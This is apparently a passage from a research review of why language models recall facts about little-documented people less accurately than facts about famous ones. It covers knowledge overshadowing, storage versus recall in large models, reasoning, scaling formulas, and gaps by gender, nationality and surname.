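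The result makes sense given how much storage each group needs. Storing a thousand people takes about 65,000 bits including their names, or around 32,000 weights, however often the text repeats their facts. Storing a hundred million people would take billions of weights. So in this experiment, the worst competition for a little-documented person came from huge numbers of other little-documented people. But Allen-Zhu and Li trained eight times longer to keep the number of readings at 100, which a developer with a fixed budget could not do. Real celebrities also have far more than six facts each.

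The loss also depends on whether a model can identify which text is worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every biography in the first group, as a web page might start with "wikipedia.org". This reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 readings instead of 100, the models matched those trained for 100 readings without the extra text.

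### When a frequent answer replaces a rare one

Overshadowing can affect even facts that a model has the capacity to store. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* for cases in which a model answers as if part of the question were missing. This can happen even when all of the training text is true, because the error comes from combining pieces of different true statements.

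A year later, in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the group measured how this depends on the data. They trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained some tokens shared with other sequences, a few distinguishing tokens and an answer. The m sequences in the frequent set led to one answer, while the n sequences in the rare set had the same shared tokens but led to another. The group calculated the relative error rate R by dividing the rate at which a model wrongly gave the frequent answer to rare sequences by the rate at which it correctly gave that answer to frequent ones.

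They varied three quantities one at a time. Relative popularity P is m/n, from 2 to 100. Relative length L is the combined length of the shared and distinguishing tokens, divided by the length of the distinguishing tokens alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the only distinguishing word is "singer", and L is 7. (One model answered with Kim Jong Un, who is not a singer.) The third quantity is the model's size S. The fitted law has the same form for each:

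R = α log(P/P_c)

R = β log(L/L_c)

R = γ log(S/S_c),

where α, β, γ and the quantities with a subscript c are constants. Raising P from 2 to 10 therefore adds as much to the error rate as raising it from 10 to 50. Larger models made more of these errors, although they can store rarer facts. Scaling up may therefore reduce one kind of harm while making the other worse.

The researchers then used the law to predict error rates for existing models fine-tuned on invented facts written in ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, or about 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50%.

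That is fairly accurate, but the logarithm can only be an approximation, since it would eventually predict rates above 100%. The group's 2024 results with random sequences show the rates leveling off:

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
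| Llama-2, 7 billion | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The effect of size is also less regular than the law predicts. Averaged over the four ratios, the error rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for the one with 2.8 billion weights, with little change in between. The gap between Pythia and Llama-2 is larger, but they differ in more than size.

Zhang and colleagues found an example of the problem involving people in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. They asked it who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The correct answer is Yi Tay, but the model named Kaplan, an author of a far better-known paper on scaling laws. The shared phrase "scaling laws" apparently outweighed the rest of the title.

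*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models made fewer errors on questions about scientists when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. It measured fame by the length, page views and external links of the scientists' Wikipedia articles. The pattern held in every model setting. For one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% in the other cases. Perhaps a model that has stored more about a famous scientist can more easily rule that person out. The paper attributes the errors to strong associations between particular people and particular institutions, awards or fields, which can outweigh the detail that decides the question, rather than to a simple preference for famous names.

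These results are compatible because, in the fitted law, P counts how often similar wording leads to a particular answer. Facts about a famous person can therefore crowd out the right answer only if the question resembles text that usually leads to those facts. This explains why overshadowing had little chance to appear in the 2023 experiment. Many well-documented people shared Anya's first name, but their facts were random, so no single wrong answer was associated with "Anya". Overshadowing is much more likely for an accountant who has the same full name as a footballer, because nearly every sentence with that name leads to facts about football.

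Such namesakes may confuse a model in the way contradictory facts do. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on pairs of biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each pair disagreed on one fact, such as the person's university. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, predictions grew steadily more certain up to about layer 40, as they did without the conflict, then became less certain as the competing answers gained probability. The study didn't test namesakes, but if a model doesn't distinguish an accountant from a footballer with the same name, their biographies would look like two conflicting descriptions of one man.

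Overshadowed facts can still be in the model. In a 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared a model's answers to the full question with its answers when they masked the distinguishing words, then favored the answers that those words made more likely. In one test, on questions about when events happened, this raised a Llama-2 model's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% without retraining, so the model must have stored many of the correct answers it had failed to give.

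### Names that look familiar

A model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer questions about people it has learned little about. Some models have internal signals that could help them do this. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

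Researchers found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that were active almost only on known names, and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature.

To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers changed their strength in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, even one about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model declined slightly less often and invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it would otherwise have declined to describe. The unknown-name feature also reduced the attention that moves facts from a name to the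 answer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A signal to decline to answer is on by default, and features for known names switch it off. The model declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, it answered quite consistently that he plays chess.

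The mechanism can also misfire without any intervention. According to Anthropic, this can happen when the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Recognizing the name switches off the signal for declining, so the model gives a plausible answer instead. Someone with an unfamiliar name may be safer from this than someone whose name appears in a few lists of conference speakers. The accountant with a footballer's name could be worst off, since the name is very familiar, but only because of the footballer. False answers about private people have already led to legal complaints.

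Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer questions about people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested models on people with very different levels of recognition. Some models often answered "unknown" for little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography, even if it described the wrong person. However, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that declines to answer about unfamiliar names will do so more often for rarely mentioned people, including when the model could have answered correctly.

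### When help outweighs harm

Text about well-documented people can help and harm at the same time because it affects different parts of the process. A better shared route from names to facts helps with everyone, while a fact below the storage threshold, or a name that resembles a famous one, causes trouble for particular people. A rough way to combine the effects is

accuracy ≈ s × e × (1 − o),

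where s is the share of facts the model has stored, e is the share of stored facts it can extract when nothing overshadows them, and o is the share of those that another answer overshadows. Real effects won't multiply this neatly, but the formula shows what matters most.

In the 2023 experiment, adding people raised e from about 4% to 87%, while s stayed close to 1 and o close to 0. Suppose instead that a model has stored half the facts about a group and can extract 80% of them, so its accuracy is 40%. If added text about famous people raises e to 84% but pushes some rare facts below the threshold, lowering s from 50% to 47%, accuracy falls to 39.5% even though extraction has improved.

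Extra text about famous people should therefore help more than it harms when a model has stored most of the facts about other people but can extract few of them, as with the original biographies. It is more likely to do harm when extraction already works well and many facts are only just above the threshold. This would make it riskier for a small model trained on a broad mixture than for a large one. An individual is most at risk when their name or description usually leads to somebody else's facts, and a larger model may not reduce that risk.

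A direct test could repeat the 2023 experiment using a model with about 4 million weights, too few to store the facts about everyone, and give some of the little-documented people the same names as well-documented ones. Comparing the model's accuracy on these people with its accuracy on the other little-documented people would separate errors caused by confusing people who share a name from errors caused by limited storage.

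## What large models show: rare facts are often stored but not recalled

Commercial models are far larger than the ones in these experiments. To find out why they give wrong answers about obscure subjects, Calderon and colleagues measured storage and recall separately in 13 models, from Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers wrote ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and graded about 4.5 million responses. The storage test gave the models the Wikipedia passage that preceded each fact. The recall test left the passage out and also included reverse questions.

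Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. But the share that it had stored but could not recall without first reasoning rose to as much as 40%.

### The popularity gap

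Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth to see whether rare facts are harder to store or harder to recall. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled immediately | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled immediately or after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

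Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model immediately recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. If it had stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled the stored ones no better, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. The difference in storage therefore accounts for about 3 of the 24 percentage points between the groups, and the difference in recall accounts for the rest.

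The recall gap was also much larger than the storage gap in nine other models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not stored many of the rare facts.

Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing them did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked for the answer and 74% when asked for the subject. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the failures were on reverse questions alone. The 2023 experiment never asked reverse questions, so it would not have counted nearly half of these failures. The gap between popular and rare facts might also be different for questions that start from a name.

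When the models could choose from four possible answers, they did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better. They had apparently learned the link in both directions but couldn't always produce the answer without seeing it.

### What it means for a fact to be stored

The storage test gives the model a lot of context, typically about 100 words before the missing answer. The model from the 2023 experiment that had trained on one biography per person would have passed a test like this on nearly every fact, even though it could answer almost no questions. So a high storage score doesn't show that a model has linked a fact to the subject's name. Like that small model, large models may fail on rare facts because they can produce them only when given the surrounding text.

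A smaller hint would make a stricter test. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a method that gives the model only the first token of the right answer, so the model has to produce the rest. The paper compares this with giving the first token of a wrong answer of the same type that was equally likely beforehand.

A model may also complete a passage but fail to answer a question for a different reason. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) argues that models store the same fact separately for different kinds of task. If so, a model that fails on a question may lack the copy it needs for questions, and the apparent recall failure would be partly a storage failure.

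Some recall failures may also arise after pretraining. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on one specialist field lowered its score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice exams stayed the same or rose slightly. The exams cover different facts from TriviaQA, so this comparison can't show that the model still stored the facts it failed to recall.

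### The people missing from the benchmark

Even the least popular fifth of subjects in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark have their own Wikipedia pages. Developers tend to favor Wikipedia as training text, and the benchmark's facts come from opening article summaries of at least 50 words. A retired accountant mentioned only in a local newspaper notice is much less well documented than any of these subjects. The model may not have stored anything about him, so the 94.5% figure is not evidence about people like him. The benchmark also covers bands, films, places and events, and the popularity results don't separate people from these other subjects.

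Page views are a rough measure of how much training text a subject has. Counts of a subject's appearances in Wikidata may not be much better. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between the logarithms of these counts and of counts in a large training corpus. Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure to show an even larger gap. That seems likely, since a noisy measure puts some well-documented subjects in the rare group and vice versa.

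### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This can help them recall facts as well as do arithmetic, though it is less obvious why it helps with recall. In Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare subjects and 11.3 points for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 21.4 points to 12.5. With reasoning, the model recalled rare facts about as well as it recalled popular ones without it.

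Reasoning recovered about 55% of the rare facts that the model had stored but failed to recall immediately, compared with about 73% of the popular ones. The gap between rare and popular facts still narrowed in percentage points because rare facts had more room for improvement.

Reasoning seems to work mainly by retrieving facts that the model already has. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but not recalled, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored. It did not narrow the popularity gap in GPT-4.1-mini or the Gemma models, which were not trained to reason and were only told to reason step by step. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that even models trained to reason don't do their best reasoning on recall questions by default, and that further training with rewards can improve it.

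In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning improves Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. They replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra tokens apparently give the model more computation to find the answer, regardless of their content. But the repeated sentence never helped as much as real reasoning.

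The rest of the benefit came largely from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave it the facts from its own list, except the one that revealed the answer. The model was right again, but meaningless text of similar length didn't help.

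Here, facts about some people help a model recall a fact about another because the kings belong to one sequence, so each is a clue to the next. Facts about other people helped in a different way in the 2023 experiment, where the invented people had no connection to one another. An accountant with one newspaper notice has few related facts that a model could use as clues.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer if the related facts it recalls are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the model's reasoning on one set of questions. The final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. The risk is probably greater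 for little-documented people, because the model has fewer true facts about them.

### Model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how factual accuracy depends on both model size and the amount of text on a topic. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. Each reference received a score from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, had the right details and fitted the topic. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the average score on a topic was close to

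quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18%. It gives these scores for three sizes of model:

| Weights | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
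|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A model must be about twice as large to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many works. Larger models also gave correct references to less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama models referenced correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-weight model and 806 for the 405-billion-weight model.

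Smith and colleagues explain the formula by proposing that a model represents more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts interfere with one another. In a model with N usable directions, the interference is roughly 1/√N, and the model can recall a fact if that fact's signal is stronger than the interference. More text on a fact strengthens its signal, and a larger model has less interference. The data fit this explanation, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

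By this formula, a tenfold increase in size would let a model handle topics with over 1,000 times fewer works, whereas in Gu and colleagues' experiments it let a model learn facts only roughly 14 times rarer. But the two results measure different things. S is a poor guide to how often any particular reference appears in a model's training data, because another thousand papers on climate change mostly add new references rather than repeat old ones. The scores also combine storage and recall, and nobody has tested whether the same numbers apply to facts about people.

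### How often and in what form a name appears

Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models, with up to 1 billion weights, on English Wikipedia, so they could count mentions directly. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. This makes sense, since a thousand articles about a politician's speeches don't help with a question about her birthplace. The largest model got about 66% of questions right when subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions, most of which concern rare facts.

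Increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion weights helped mainly with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared eight models with 172 million to 432 million weights, also trained on Wikipedia. They found instead that the larger models did better on rare facts but not consistently better on common ones. Accuracy was between 26% and 33% for facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences and between 79% and 89% for more common facts.

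The results may disagree because the tests differed. Gottesman and colleagues had their models produce the answer, while Christoph and colleagues had theirs rank a list of possible answers. A somewhat larger model might store enough about a rare fact to rank the right answer highly but not enough to produce it. This would fit the Gemma results, where larger models stored more facts that they couldn't recall.

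Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve to their results, which starts at 12% for facts with no matching sentence. They suggest that their search missed some sentences or that models infer some facts from others. In the second case, other text would help, but the help would depend on what the text says, unlike in the 2023 experiment.

How a text refers to people also seems to matter. Gottesman and colleagues looked at facts that appeared in more than ten Wikipedia passages. They found that passages about the facts their model got right more often named both the subject and the answer, instead of using a pronoun or description. The difference was small except for facts with over a thousand passages. There was no difference for the rarest facts, because nearly all their passages used explicit names. These Wikipedia findings are only a correlation. In the 2023 experiment, questions about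 the little-documented people were also easier to answer when their biographies repeated the full name.

A person can also appear under several names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of a model with 12 billion weights depended on how often the training text mentioned an entity and how often it did so by the name used in the question. The total number of mentions mattered more, which suggests that what a model learns under one name is partly available under another.

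### Why these results neither confirm nor refute transfer

All of these models have trained on text about famous people, so no observational study of them can show how well they would answer questions about everyone else without that text. Smith and colleagues' formula, for example, has no term for text on other topics. If such text helps with every topic, the benefit is part of the constant −5.19.

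A group can benefit greatly from text about other people and still be behind, so the remaining gap between popular and rare facts doesn't refute transfer. In the 2023 experiment, adding well-documented people raised accuracy on the rest to 86.8%, still below the 96.6% they would have reached with five varied biographies each.

Good recall of rare facts does not prove transfer either. Gemini 3 Pro immediately recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, while the small model without added people answered 4.4% of questions. Text about famous people could explain some of this difference, but ordinary pretraining differs from the experiment in several other ways.

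One difference is that text is repeated much less. Developers often remove duplicates because repetition increases memorization and too much of it can make a model worse, according to the research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025). A model trained on a page only once or twice may fail to store its facts, but it may also never memorize the page as a fixed sequence, which was the problem that adding people to the training data solved.

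Real documents are also more varied. An obscure scientist with a Wikipedia page may also appear in a university profile and an obituary, each with the facts in a different order. That makes the scientist somewhat well documented, and a model might learn to recall the facts from the name without help from text about celebrities.

Text about subjects other than celebrities could also teach this skill. The web describes cities, companies, films and football clubs many times in different words, and it has many quizzes and question-and-answer pages. In the 2023 experiments, mixing questions about some people into pretraining raised accuracy on questions about others. If all this text teaches a model to look up facts by name, removing every famous person from the training data might change very little, even if the mechanism from those experiments operates in large models.

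No published experiment on real text appears to have changed the coverage of one group of people and measured accuracy on another. Chan and colleagues came closest. They selected passages from ordinary training text so that all entities appeared about equally often. Besides comparing countries, they trained models to say which of two people was born more recently. Early in training, the models tended to pick the person mentioned more often. This tendency was weaker when the added practice sentences mentioned everyone equally often. Evening out the ordinary text made less difference than it had for countries.

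But this changed the coverage of everyone at once, so it can't show whether text about one group helped the model answer questions about another. Chan and colleagues also point out that selecting passages by the names in them changes what the text is about. A model might get fewer passages on American politics and more on tropical fruit in Madagascar, and either change could affect what it learns.

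An experiment that removed text about famous people would have the same problem. Researchers could use Gottesman and colleagues' annotated Wikipedia to find every passage about them, including those that say only "she" or "the president". But many of these passages also mention their less famous colleagues and relatives, so deleting them would remove text about the people the model is meant to be tested on. The researchers would have to ask the model only about people who never appear alongside anyone famous, and replace the deleted passages with equally varied text about something else.

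## Whether the gaps follow gender, nationality and ethnicity

Models recall facts about popular subjects much better than facts about obscure ones, and many social minorities get less coverage than other groups, so models might answer questions about their members less accurately. The evidence for this is mixed. Gender gaps are mostly small and tend to favor whichever group is more prominent. Gaps between countries are often larger, though most of the evidence is about statistics and events, not people. The clearest gap that remains after controlling for prominence affects researchers with common East Asian surnames, though errors in the control may explain part of it.

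### Question sets dominated by American men

An early study, *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber, 2021), found little sign of unequal accuracy. It examined four widely used question sets: Natural Questions, drawn from web searches; TriviaQA, from popular trivia; SQuAD, from Wikipedia articles; and Quizbowl, from academic quizzes. The researchers identified the people in each question and looked up their gender, nationality and profession in Wikidata. Depending on the set, only 5% to 28% of the test questions about people involved a woman. Americans were the largest national group in every set except TriviaQA, which had more Britons.

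The researchers then tested one leading system on each set. Nationality made no statistically significant difference in any of them. Gender made a significant difference only in Natural Questions, where accuracy was 82% on questions about women and 71% on questions about men. That difference was no longer significant once they accounted for profession and question difficulty. Profession was related to accuracy in three of the four sets. In Quizbowl, the best predictor was whether the person had appeared more than twice in the training questions, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 6.8.

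These systems found answers in text they were given or retrieved, so the results are weak evidence about what a model can recall from its weights. Most nationalities also had so few questions that chance could produce a difference as large as the one between quizbowl accuracy for Dutch people (55.6%) and Irish people (87.5%).

Gor and colleagues also warn that differences in profession can hide a gap, because many of the women in Natural Questions are entertainers. Suppose a system correctly answers 85% of questions about male entertainers and 60% about male scientists, but 83% and 55% about women in the same professions. If entertainers make up 40% of the men and 80% of the women, and scientists the rest, overall accuracy is 70% for men and 77.4% for women, although the system does worse on women in both professions, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

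### Gender gaps and prominence

In *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had won each Nobel Prize, who had won the Oscars for best actor and best actress, and who had founded the start-ups on a Forbes list. The table shows how often the models gave a wrong name or no name at their least random setting.

| People | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
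|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Start-up founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |

GPT-3.5 did worse on female Oscar winners than on male ones, but better on female Nobel laureates than on male ones. Both differences match the amount of text about each group. On average, Google returned 17% fewer results for the women than for the men among Oscar winners, but 3.6 times as many for the women among Nobel laureates. Only about 5% of the laureates are women, so a few very famous ones, such as Marie Curie, may account for much of their average.

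GPT-4 made so few errors about the prizewinners that any gap between groups could only be small. It was slightly more accurate about female founders than male founders, but it also invented names more often for companies founded by women and declined to answer more often for companies founded by men. A model can therefore be similarly accurate about two groups while making more false statements about one of them.

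A larger and more recent audit, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, covered 36 models. Each model received a person's name, job and field and had to state facts about that person. A model counted as recognizing the person if it gave at least one specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed from the question. Among computer science faculty in the audit, the average recognition rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, so the average man was recognized by about three more of the 36 models than the average woman.

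The gap was smaller in two other groups of researchers (2.5 and 5.5 points) and among writers and comedians (about 1.5 points), and all of these differences could be due to chance. Men led by 21 points among actors and 27 among athletes, but the paper attributes this to the men in those samples being more famous.

Each of these comparisons is within a single profession, but none controls for how much text there is about each person. The male professors may have had longer careers or more citations, for example. The audit also inferred gender from first names with a tool that can't classify most Chinese and Korean names, so it leaves out many East Asian researchers. The audit shows a modest gap among computer science professors, but it doesn't show whether models treat equally documented men and women differently.

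### What a control for popularity can hide

Researchers can compare men and women with the same amount of training text to find out whether models answer questions about them equally well. However, this comparison leaves out any disadvantage that one group has because less is written about it. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in the number of documents about a person, and women get half as many documents as men with the same careers. Accuracy would be about 3 points lower for these women (10 × log₁₀ 2), but an audit that compared only men and women with equal numbers of documents would show no gap.

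Controlling for popularity can also fail to remove differences in how much has been written about people, because page views are a very poor guide to which of two obscure people has more text about them. If obscure women have less written about them than obscure men with the same page views, accuracy will be lower for the women even after the control.

Most audits also cover only people with an entry in Wikipedia or Wikidata. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) analyzed the records of more than 6 million people. Women made up 28.7% of those with a stated gender. Only 38% of the people had a recorded citizenship, and about 53% of those citizenships were in Western Europe and North America. Of the birthplaces Kronk could classify, 2.5% were rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4%.

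Historical coverage is even more concentrated. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) counted 237,000 people born between 1100 and 1900 who had a known occupation and Wikipedia biographies in at least two languages. Of these, 77.9% had lived in Europe or North America.

If a Nigerian scientist has to achieve more than an American one to get an entry, the Nigerians in an audit will be unusually accomplished. Models may then answer questions about them as well as they do about the Americans, but do much worse on Nigerian scientists in general. The same could be true of women.

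Controlling for profession raises similar problems. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, reports that white people make up 37% of the people in the database but 84% of the scientists. A comparison among scientists therefore has few people from other ethnic groups, and it leaves out everyone who isn't listed as a scientist because of unequal access to science or unequal recognition in it. An audit should give the gap both with and without controls, since one measures the difference within a profession and the other measures the difference overall.

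### Popularity and retrieval in a worldwide benchmark

Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2025) built *ADAM*, a benchmark of biographical questions meant to cover the whole world. They selected about 1,650 people from a database of about 4 million, choosing some from every country at three levels of popularity, measured by page views. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions about each person in English and in a language of the person's birthplace. Some questions test simple recall, while others require tasks such as comparing two people's work.

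GPT-4 correctly answered about 65% of questions about the least popular people and over 90% about the most popular. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights went from just over 20% to between 50% and 60%. The researchers set the popularity levels separately within each country, so these gaps aren't caused by Americans making up most of the popular group. But this also means that a "popular" person from a small country may have fewer page views than an "unpopular" American, so the levels can't show whether nationality matters when page views are equal. The paper doesn't report accuracy by region or gender.

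Cekinmez and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which a system looks up the person in the database and gives the model the entry along with the question. This raised most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores above 95%. Qwen2.5's scores rose from below 40% to well above 70% for people at the top two levels of popularity. Without retrieval, models did slightly better in the language of the person's birthplace than in English, and retrieval largely removed this difference.

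The researchers conclude that retrieval reduces the popularity gap but doesn't close it. On simple recall questions that contained only text, however, models with retrieval did about as well on the least popular people as on the most popular, or better. A clear gap remained when the questions included a photograph of the person's face, perhaps because the system then had more trouble finding the right entry.

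These conditions favored retrieval because the database had an entry for everyone in the benchmark. The researchers had excluded people without a recorded birth date, nationality or birthplace, and those whose English Wikipedia article had no views in 2024. Retrieval can make up for a model's poor recall of a person with a short article, but it can't help when no available document describes the person.

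### Gaps between countries

Heads of state are useful for comparing countries because they all have the same job. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write biographies of the people who led each country in 2015 and checked what share of the claims English Wikipedia supported. In the English biographies, the share was 60.7% for both African and European leaders, 61.3% for Asian leaders and 63.2% for leaders in the Americas.

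These differences are small, although the method counts a true claim as wrong if Wikipedia doesn't mention it, which penalizes leaders with short articles. But nearly every head of state is well documented by ordinary standards, so the result is weak evidence of how models do on a Ghanaian accountant compared with one from Ohio.

The differences were larger in some other languages. In Chinese biographies, Wikipedia supported 45.3% of the claims about African leaders and 51.4% of those about European leaders. The average across all leaders was 48.7% in Chinese, compared with 61.5% in English. Because of this gap between languages, a Chinese speaker could get a less accurate biography of Angela Merkel than an English speaker would, even if models were equally accurate about leaders from every continent.

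*NaijaFacts* (2026) separated the effect of country from the effect of language with 100 questions about national population and health statistics, written in Nigerian languages and translated into English. All eight models tested, including two adapted for Nigeria, did far better on figures for the United Kingdom and the United States than on Nigerian ones. Asking in English made almost no difference. The models therefore seem to contain less information about Nigeria, whatever language the user writes in.

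Other research finds gaps between countries. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), the 2024 benchmark WorldBench used World Bank statistics to test models and found higher error rates for lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events and found substantial differences between regions in every model. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

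But models don't always do best on Western countries. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) looked for the same pattern as WorldBench in questions that combine times and places. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights did best on questions involving African countries and significantly worse on those about North American cities. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models sometimes did better on questions about India, China and Japan than on questions about Germany or Spain.

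All of these tests are about countries, and a model that doesn't know Nigeria's infant mortality rate may still know a lot about Nigerian novelists. In the audit of 36 models, the average recognition rate for computer science faculty was 64% in the United States, 33% in China and 26% in India. These are the countries where the researchers work, which may not match their nationality or ethnicity.

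The comparison between countries doesn't control for citations. But even among equally cited faculty at American universities, those at MIT and Berkeley had higher recognition rates than those at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. The paper's explanation is that some institutions and countries produce more English-language newsletters, podcasts and tutorials about their research. If so, much of the gap between countries comes from differences in documentation that citation counts don't measure.

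### Why transfer might be weaker for real groups

Like the other studies of large models, these audits can't measure cross-group transfer, but they show how real groups differ from the invented groups in the 2023 experiment. Several of these differences could make text about well-documented people less helpful.

**Shared names.** *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measured how many of 140 models recognized each of 345 computer science researchers. After controlling for citations, it found an average recognition rate of 22.6% for researchers with common East Asian surnames and 44.6% for those with uniquely spelled names. The first group included many names that were very short or had only an initial before the surname.

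Sharing a name with other people can make someone harder for models to recognize, whatever their ethnicity. Eric Mitchell led the work on a well-known training method, but only 57% of the models recognized him, possibly because most web pages with his name are about a film director and other people. This problem is especially likely with Chinese names. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) collected 1.34 million pairs of researchers' names and countries, and Chinese names made up about 45% of the names that appeared in more than one country.

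A general preference for Western names seems a less likely cause. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined the names that three models invented when asked who wrote academic papers. Chinese names made up 17.3% of the invented names and 16.2% of the names in the dataset of real papers. This evidence is indirect, because inventing names in the right proportions is a different task from recalling facts about particular people.

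The measured gap at equal citations may also be overstated, because citation databases confuse people who share a name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that some researchers who seemed highly cited but little known had been credited with work by namesakes in other fields. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) found that authors with Asian surnames were 17% of the biologists in its data but at least 62% of those misidentified when a database relied on initials. If common names inflate citation counts, controlling for citations matches researchers who have those names with more prominent researchers.

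There is evidence that shared names reduce accuracy, but it doesn't address transfer. Still, learning to look up facts by name is less useful when hundreds of people share the name.

A man's name may be spelled Mohammed in one document and Muhammad in another, especially if it comes from a language with a different script. For a little-documented person, this divides an already small amount of text between two spellings. Tests of models on alternative names suggest that facts learned under one name are partly available under another, so the loss is probably only partial. Those tests didn't compare ethnic groups or measure transfer from famous to little-documented people.

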